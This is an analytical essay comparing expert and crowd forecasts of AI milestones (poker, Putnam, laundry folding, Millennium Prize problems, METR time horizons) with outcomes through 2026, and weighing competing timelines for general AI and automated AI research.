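The dates forecast for narrow skills fall decades before those for general AI, so only the narrow forecasts in these surveys can be scored so far. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked at least 24 researchers about each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The combined forecasts gave 20 of the tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so most of the list could be checked by the summer of 2026. The team asked about all 32 tasks again in 2022 and 2023, and added seven more in 2023. In each round they also asked about jobs such as truck driver and surgeon.

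### Fourteen milestones and their outcomes

The table gives the year by which each survey put the chance of success at 50%.

| Task or job | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2027 | By 2028 | Met in 2019 |
| Write readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2025 | By 2028 | Met in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2025 | By 2028 | Met in 2023 |
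| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training | 2024 | 2027 | By 2028 | Met since 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | By 2033 | Met in 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs met in 2026; choice of theorems less clear |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | Met in 2026 |
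| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list | 2049 | 2032 | By 2033 | No known case |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | 2032 | By 2033 | Unmet in 2023; few reasons to try |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | By 2028 | Unmet in 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop worker | 2022 | 2027 | By 2033 | Robots fold, but slowly |
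| Install the wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 | Unmet |
| Truck driver | 2027 | After 2027 | About 2035 | Driverless on some routes |
| Surgeon | 2053 | After 2053 | After 2053 | Unmet |

The columns are only roughly comparable. The 2016 and 2023 dates come from averaged curves, while most of the 2022 dates are medians of individual answers, which the writer Scott Alexander compared with outcomes up to 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The two measures can differ widely. For the Go task in 2016, the averaged curve gives 2034 and Alexander's median is 2024. Entries such as "by 2028" are limits inferred from the order of the milestones in Grace and colleagues' chart.

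Whether a milestone has been met also depends on its exact wording. The translation milestone sets only an amateur standard, which language models now reach, but it includes difficult languages such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Because the survey's forecasts concern feasibility, the lack of a demonstration does not prove a forecast wrong. For example, laboratories gain little by training a Go program on only 50,000 games, and a novelist who relied on AI to write a best-seller might not disclose it.

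Judges can disagree even about the easier cases. In his list for the 2016 survey, Alexander marks eleven milestones as met by 2023. In his list for the 2022 survey, he marks nine, because he counts transcribing speech and rebuilding a scene from a video as unmet.

### How the 2016 forecasts scored

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, 2023) is the most careful grading of the 2016 forecasts. Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. He estimated from the respondents' probabilities that they had expected about nine by then.

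He then calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*:

*B* = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*.

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. Their score would have been 0.26 if every predicted wait had been one and a half times as long, and 0.27 if every wait had been two-thirds as long. So on average, the experts had the pace about right.

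The experts knew less about which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine successes but had no idea which would have given every task a 28% chance and scored about 0.22. The experts' knowledge of the individual tasks improved on that by only 0.03, and this advantage would have disappeared if Levermore had reversed his judgement on three of the tasks they thought unlikely. Still, they knew something about the order, since the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts at random among the tasks. In his view, AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

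Levermore's method has some limitations. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had named, so a task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten counted as 10% between those dates. He also used only the answers from people who named years, because the other respondents gave no probabilities for dates before 2026. As with HLMI, those other respondents were sometimes less optimistic. They gave AI a median 27.5% chance of composing a top-40 song within ten years, while people who named years gave it a 50% chance.

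### Forecasting what had already happened

Alexander also found that the 2016 forecasts were not consistently early or late, since six milestones arrived sooner than expected and six arrived later. The 2022 forecasts were much less accurate, even though respondents had six more years of evidence. Nine milestones arrived sooner than the median forecast and none arrived later. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

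This contrast is partly due to when he graded the forecasts. The earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so grading in 2023 could show that events had happened earlier than forecast, but not that any forecast had been over-optimistic.

Some forecasts were wrong when they were made because machines could already do the tasks. Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016, including some that AI had already done, so that the surveys would be comparable. A poker program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected this milestone in 2027. Programs could write quicksort, a standard sorting method, by 2021, but respondents expected that in 2025.

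Some respondents may have assumed that a question about the future would not ask about something already done. But Alexander points to five other milestones that nobody had met when the survey closed. His judges found that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months later, met all five. The respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable for the task's difficulty, whatever the year. An easy task gets about three years, a moderately hard one five to ten, and a very hard one about fifty. If respondents had done only this, every forecast date would have been six years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey, and if they had kept to their earlier dates, none would have changed. The median date was three years later.

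This makes the good score from 2016 less impressive. Someone who always answers "about seven years" will be accurate when the event happens to be seven years away, but badly wrong when giving the same answer six years later. Researchers can't distinguish that habit from real foresight using a single survey's score, but they can by asking the same question again in later years.

### Mathematics before the best-seller

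The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2016, the combined forecast for when AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam contest was 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The 2016 forecast was therefore about 25 years too late. The median answer in 2022 was 2027, two years too late.

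Forecasters did not make the same correction for research. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the combined forecast was 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for top journals and 27 years for it to solve a long-standing unsolved problem. They say respondents expected a best-selling novel about 20 years before either achievement. The dates show only that the gap is at least 12 years, since the novel was forecast for 2033 at the latest and the theorems for 2045, but respondents clearly expected the novel first.

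After ChatGPT's release, the forecasts also changed for the wrong skill. Among people who named years, the typical wait for AI to write a best-selling novel fell by about six years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the wait for it to produce publishable theorems did not change. Respondents had seen ChatGPT write fluent prose and make elementary mistakes in arithmetic, and they seem to have expected both to continue.

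In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. The survey question gives the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, as examples, and the combined forecast had put such a result in 2050. There were other similar results that autumn. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

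The survey question also requires the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans". Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) describes a clear example, in which an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a method for solving a standard logic problem much faster than most researchers had thought possible.

The milestone for publishable theorems is in one respect harder to judge, because the machine must also generate the theorems, whereas in the famous cases people had posed the question long before. Choosing a theorem that other mathematicians will find interesting is a separate skill from proving one, and these results are weaker evidence of it. Still, a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably find publishable statements of its own, and the feasibility rule allows a laboratory a year to build such a system.

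Mathematics probably came first partly because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a developer can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward only the correct solutions. No comparable check exists for novels. Book sales also depend on publicity, fashion and the author's name, so the best-seller milestone partly measures things other than writing. Respondents in 2023 may have ranked the two tasks by how hard they are for people, and far more people can write a readable story than a new proof.

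### Work done by hand

Forecasts for skilled handwork, by contrast, have mostly been too early. In 2016 the combined forecast put laundry folding 5.6 years away, sooner than translating text or writing simple Python code. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, but it was much slower than a person. The milestone requires the speed of a typical shop worker, so the forecast was at least two years too early, and probably more.

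These jobs involve more than their main skill. In 2025 the US company Aurora began running trucks with no driver between Dallas and Houston, although it soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. A truck driver also handles city streets, bad weather, loading and paperwork. The 2016 forecast for truck driving was 2027, which has not quite arrived, but by 2023 the combined forecast had moved to about 2035.

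Surgery is further away. In 2025 a robot at Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without help. It worked on organs outside the body and took longer than a surgeon would. This considerable advance came well before a forecast date of 2053, but it covers a small part of one operation.

The errors about handwork look smaller than the errors about mathematics partly because the full error of a forecast that was too early is unknown until the skill is achieved. Once AI won at the Putnam level, it was clear that the forecast had been 25 years too late. The earliest date on the 2016 list was 2019, so no forecast on it can yet be more than about seven years too early. If robots cannot fold laundry at a shop worker's speed until 2040, the forecast of 2022 will have been 18 years too early.

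### The tournament and the mathematics olympiad

People outside AI research also underestimated progress in mathematics. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity. Grace and colleagues count 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risks, and 15 experts on existential risk in general among those who forecast the danger from AI. Participants also answered questions about the near future, so the organisers could check their accuracy without waiting until 2100.

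Four of these questions concerned AI. Three asked about scores on the well-known tests MATH (competition maths problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth asked whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2025, the organisers published the following probabilities, which each group had given to AI doing at least as well as it did.

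| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Even observers much closer to the event had little warning. Grace and colleagues note that in April 2024 a widely read annual review of AI still listed competition mathematics among the skills in which AI trailed people. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard.

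Both groups were too cautious, but the AI experts were less so on every question. Dividing the probability the experts gave to each result by the superforecasters' probability gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four results depend on how quickly language models improved, so a forecaster who underestimated that would get all four wrong. The evidence is therefore closer to a single ratio of three or four. The superforecasters made a large error about AI despite their record of accuracy on politics and economics.

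### The 2025 survey of benchmarks

In a later survey, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers for predictions about the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results. The 421 respondents followed AI closely, but most were fairly new to the field. Of the 73% who had worked on or studied AI, four-fifths had done so for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so they expected much faster progress than ESPAI's respondents did.

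| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 41% |
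| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were accurate, but the low starting scores make two of them look slightly better than they were. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. The RE-Bench result comes from running one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, so a stronger model might have exceeded the forecast.

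Forecasters were most clearly wrong about Cybench. Epoch AI infers from the few dozen explanations respondents wrote that some did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might attract regulators. A forecaster can understand the technology and still be wrong about how companies will behave.

Respondents' forecasts were less accurate outside the benchmarks. They predicted about half the actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, would still have produced only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated public concern threefold.

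The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in each of three areas. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' skill.

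### METR's time horizon

A benchmark with a top score of 100% stops being informative once models approach it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure with no fixed ceiling. It times human experts on a range of software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time that a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is roughly

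*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ],

where *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which *P* is 80%. It is always shorter than *h*. The time refers to how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner.

In the LEAP round that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would achieve by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

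The record had passed the public's median forecast within three weeks. To reach the experts' median, it would have to rise only another 10% in the more than seven months that remained. Since a record can only rise, all three forecasts were almost certainly too low, although METR's estimates become less precise as tasks get longer.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, about a working day. The median years were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Compared with the forecasts for 2026, these dates imply a sharp slowdown. The horizon would double about every seven months as it rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, but only about every 34 months as it rises from 3.4 to 8 hours by the middle of 2030.

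These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps few individual experts held that exact combination. Progress could also slow, for example if long tasks require skills that short ones do not test. But the experts' median forecast roughly continued the trend for the near future and departed from it for the longer term. Respondents forecasting general AI may likewise extend current progress for a year or two and then choose a distant date that sounds reasonable.

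The superforecasters gave an earlier date than the experts this time, although in the 2022 tournament they had been the more sceptical group on every AI benchmark. Superforecasters as a group no longer lean towards slow progress on such measures, but the panels are different, so this does not prove that individuals learned from their mistakes.

### What a good narrow score says about a general date

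In the AI Digest survey, accuracy on narrow questions gives readers little basis for choosing between earlier and later dates for general AI. Respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

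A result can only help to decide between two views if they predicted it with different confidence. For an early and a late view of HLMI,

new odds = old odds × *P*(result, if the early view is right) / *P*(result, if the late view is right).

Suppose forecasters who expect human-level AI early see a 60% chance that AI will reach a certain score on a benchmark, and those who expect it late see a 50% chance. If AI reaches the score, that multiplies the odds in favour of the early view by only 1.2. Ten independent results like this would raise the odds about sixfold, but benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten real results provide much less evidence.

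Some people who disagree about general AI would forecast the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland expects general AI within several years and Erdil within several decades. A large part of their disagreement is about how well a high benchmark score predicts performance on real work, and no benchmark score can settle that part.

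The comparison also covers a limited range of opinion. Ninety percent of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so the "late" group mostly expected it in the 2030s. In this survey, one year of benchmark results could not show whether 2029 or 2035 was the better forecast for HLMI. The survey did not test anyone who expects HLMI in 2100, and such people might have forecast much slower progress and scored badly.

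ESPAI's results suggest that researchers do not base their forecasts of HLMI on their forecasts of narrow tasks. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys, 15 had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for HLMI moved earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years. If researchers had worked out the HLMI date from the task dates, the two would have moved together more closely. Accurate forecasts of when AI would write essays and Python code are therefore only weak evidence for the same researchers' forecast of HLMI in 2047.

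The date for HLMI depends on the last skill machines acquire. The mathematical results of 2026 show that forecasters can be wrong by decades, which is a good reason to distrust anyone who says a particular intellectual task is a generation away. But these results do little to bring HLMI closer if the remaining obstacle is wiring a house or operating on a patient. They matter more for LEAP's threshold, which leaves out physical work, though proving a theorem is still unlike managing a building project or a court case for months.

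Narrow questions could be more informative in future surveys if the organisers chose ones on which people who expect general AI early disagree with those who expect it late. They might ask whether a machine will fold laundry at a shop worker's speed by the end of 2028, or when one will complete a month of a junior accountant's work without correction. The organisers would need to publish each group's forecasts separately before the answers are known. If one group then did clearly better on several unrelated questions, its dates for general AI would deserve more weight.

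## Comparing current forecasts of general AI

The most recent forecasts of general AI also give some of the earliest arrival dates. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and a model of AI progress, brought its dates forward. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", before 2028. A week later, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under half. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had given a later date for a similar event.

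*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising LEAP's first results, writes that industry leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Two well-known sceptics in the industry expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, and Ege Erdil of Mechanize expects it to take several decades.

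| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI) | October 2023 | FAOL | 50% by 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI threshold | 50% by 2050 if it comes before 2100; otherwise about 2057 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | LEAP's AGI threshold | 50% by 2047 on the same condition; otherwise about 2054 |
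| Metaculus crowd | Updated continuously | One system that passes four set tests | April 2030 |
| METR's simple model | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | A little under 50% in 2027 |
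| Anthropic | 2025 | "Powerful AI" | By early 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By April 2025 | AGI | Within five years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something one could reasonably call AGI | Five to ten years |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About ten years |
| Ege Erdil | 2025 | General AI | Several decades |

The ESPAI dates are three years old, and researchers would probably give earlier ones today. AI Impacts presents the 2024 round with the words "sooner than we thought". Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that researchers in that round still gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which turned out to be 28 years too late.

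### Differences of definition and of belief

Lifland and colleagues disagree with LEAP's median expert about the technology, and their different definitions of skill cannot explain the gap between their forecasts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is harder to build than a system that meets LEAP's threshold, since it must beat the best experts at nearly everything, while LEAP's threshold requires only the 90th percentile on 90% of tasks. Yet the lowest figure from Lifland and colleagues for the harder system is a 35% chance before 2028, while LEAP's median expert gives the easier one only about a 20% chance by 2039.

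Other differences between the questions could explain some of the gap. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and they would count a system that exists only inside a laboratory. LEAP's system has to be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to recognise it. Suppose someone gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance before 2028, but agrees with LEAP's experts that a qualifying product has only a 20% chance by 2039. That person must believe that, if the technology arrives before 2028, regulation, price or secrecy has at least a 60% chance of keeping it from qualifying for another twelve years. Few people would accept this, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about the technology.

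Surprisingly, the AI researchers in ESPAI also gave the harder event an earlier date. HLMI is harder because it includes physical work, but their date for it is about ten years earlier than the unconditional date from LEAP's experts. The two surveys asked different people in different years, and the wording of the HLMI question also seems to lead to earlier forecasts.

Experts also disagree when they answer the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites LEAP's 2025 question about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

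Definitions matter more for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone could consistently expect it in 2027 and HLMI in 2045 if they thought automated research would do little to help robots wire houses. Metaculus's date of 2030 is also partly due to its criteria, because a system could pass the four tests without being able to do most jobs. How much these differences matter depends on whether success at one skill brings success at the others closer.

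### When AI research comes first

The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on AI research differing from other narrow skills. A machine that does AI research could improve every other system, including its own successor, whereas one that plays Go does not help anyone build a better translator.

The project models this process in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding at a leading company, until the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The project calls this point the Automated Coder. In the second, AI acquires "research taste", the judgement to choose worthwhile experiments and learn from them, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, automated researchers improve AI faster than people did, and the improved AI does still better research. This leads to Top-Expert-Dominating AI and then to systems far more capable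 than people.

The model connects the stages through "effective compute", which combines the computing power a company uses for training with the efficiency of its software. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the chips doubles effective compute. More coding labour, better research taste and more chips for experiments all make effective compute grow faster. As it grows, AI supplies more of the labour and taste.

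At first the project used METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would reach the Automated Coder stage. A weakness of this method is that nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company can do without engineers. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last. According to METR, changing only the parameter that controls the difficulty of successive doublings could move the forecast Automated Coder date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures model has 33 parameters, and METR's has eight.

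In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date, one using company revenue and the other using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its authors gave uplift the most weight. The simplest version assumes that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is *U*₀ today, the gain doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

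*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
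| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower limit | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4, the average reported by Anthropic staff in April | 3.5 months | 9 months | Spring 2027 |

The lower limit comes from a METR study that measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The staff figure may well be too high. Anthropic's surveys showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies the gain was doubling every two months. The project lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was above the company's long-term trend. A constant exaggeration would have little effect on the estimated trend, but it would distort the starting point, and the table shows that the starting point can move the date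 by years.

### What the November evidence changed

The November update relies mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7 (close to 2^0.8). In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

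A 1.7-fold acceleration in overall progress is much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in each employee's productivity, because research also requires chips for experiments, which more productive employees don't provide. If overall progress has sped up this much, AI must be speeding up the work it helps with by considerably more than 1.7 times.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

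| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Run the full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability point on the speed of software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
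| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |

The six methods agree closely, but they are far from independent because most of them use data about the same company over the same few months. If Anthropic's models are temporarily above trend, most of the dates are too early. The February date also assumes nothing about how much AI had increased the pace earlier. When the team kept only the simulations in which AI had multiplied the pace by 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

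METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If AI accounts for 80% of this, as assumed above, its own effect could range from 1.2 to 2.4. An effect of 1.2 would be unremarkable and would remove much of the case for 2027.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used a model provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge accurately how much AI helps them. METR did not conclude from this that AI was helping less than staff thought, and it also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

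The November assessment strengthens the case for the AI Futures view because METR measured the improvement in models and also asked people about their work. It shows that AI research can accelerate while people still do part of it. The forecast depends on how much of that part AI can take over by the end of 2027, which the assessment does not show.

### When the hardest tasks set the date

AI can also be extremely good at most of a job and still leave the job about as slow as before. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on whatever is essential and hard to improve. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as ever, the whole job speeds up by

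1 / [(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*].

If 90% of the work is done a hundred times as fast, the whole job gets about nine times faster. Speeding up that 90% can't make the job more than ten times faster, even if it is done instantly.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this reasoning to AI companies. If a team spends half its time on work other than coding, and both kinds of work must grow in proportion, even instant coding can only double the team's output. A company that produces many times more code than before must have got around the bottleneck or be writing less valuable code. One response to his post describes the second case, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones no more often.

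AI's abilities can be uneven even within one field, such as software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle tasks about twenty times as long as METR's time horizon suggests, if the results can be checked easily and with few resources. The author had expected a factor of about four. On tasks chosen at random from inside AI companies, the horizon is only a third to a half as long as METR's. By these estimates, the same models' time horizon can be 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of programming task than on another.

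The gaps are wider outside software. General-purpose models in the robot trials described earlier could rarely stand a bottle upright, in the same year that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI also has trouble with pictures, as OpenAI's o3 did on the ConceptARC puzzles. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), writing that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving.

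The date of general AI depends heavily on the hardest tasks, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose general AI needs ten skills, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For a 50% chance of having all ten, each would need a 93% chance. But if one advance would deliver all ten together, the chance of having them all stays at 50%. People who expect automated research to improve everything at once are in effect assuming that the skills are closely linked.

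This is also the main reply to anyone who dates general AI by its slowest part. That part will speed up if a million automated researchers start working on it, and record scores in those robot trials were doubling every couple of months even without such help. However, robots need practice in the real world, factories take time to build, and some experiments cannot be sped up. The AI Futures Project accepted a milder version of this objection in August, when it changed its model to include the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better software. In the revised model, a very fast takeoff is less likely.

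The argument is strongest for HLMI and FAOL, because they include physical work. The hardest tasks under LEAP's threshold are more likely to be ones that last for months and have no answer a computer can check. Nobody has shown that these tasks are as difficult for machines as physical ones such as picking up a bottle.

### Whether narrow success is a step at all

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that successes at single skills would lead to human-level intelligence. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had produced some impressive reactions and concluded that they were on the way to making gold. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he described the habit of treating every improved program as progress along a continuous path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart had compared this to claiming that the first monkey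 to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

Dreyfus thought there was a gap because the programs of his time worked in small, tidy settings where the programmer had already decided which facts were relevant. In ordinary life, people have to notice what matters, and they do so through bodily skills and a lifetime of familiarity with their surroundings. He thought no list of facts and rules, however long, could replace those skills and that familiarity.

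The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose estimate for analogical reasoning is among those Hanson collected from specialists, gives a more recent version of this argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she describes is that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Another is that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. She also warns that when a test has a name such as "reading comprehension", people tend to credit a program that passes it with the whole ability.

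Language models are the best evidence against this position. Their developers trained them to predict text, and the same systems turned out to translate, write code, answer medical questions and prove theorems. Dreyfus's argument about lists of facts and rules does not apply to them, since nobody wrote the rules. Todd admits he expected a large gap between solving difficult problems whose answers are known and having new ideas, but in mathematics the early steps did lead to the later ones. He joined LEAP's panel in August 2025 and at one point gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

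A defender of Mitchell's position could answer that mathematics is unusually tidy. The problem comes already stated and a computer can check the proof, so mathematics resembles the small settings Dreyfus described, even though it is extremely deep. Karpathy's complaint about AI agents in 2025 was practical. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about the bottlenecks, he replied, "Actually making it work" (quoted in FutureSearch, 2025).

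After 2026, it is difficult to deny that success on narrow tasks is some evidence of general ability. But the models' trouble with pictures and objects supports the claim that a test score is weak evidence of how well they would do work that differs from the test. Someone who accepts this claim might reasonably expect general AI in 2035 or in 2080.

### General ability without a single general system

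Every forecast in the table gives one date or one range, but AI could gain general ability task by task. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems would each do a bounded task, such as translating, designing circuits or diagnosing diseases. Some would develop new services. Once these could produce a service for nearly any task on demand, society would have general AI in practice, even if no single machine could do everything.

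This makes asking when general AI will arrive a little like asking when a country became industrial. One could choose the year of the first railway or the year in which most people worked in factories, but the choice would be somewhat arbitrary. The choice of milestone also affects which forecasts come true. A complete set of services would satisfy FAOL, but LEAP's threshold and the Metaculus question's criteria would not be met until somebody combined the abilities in one system.

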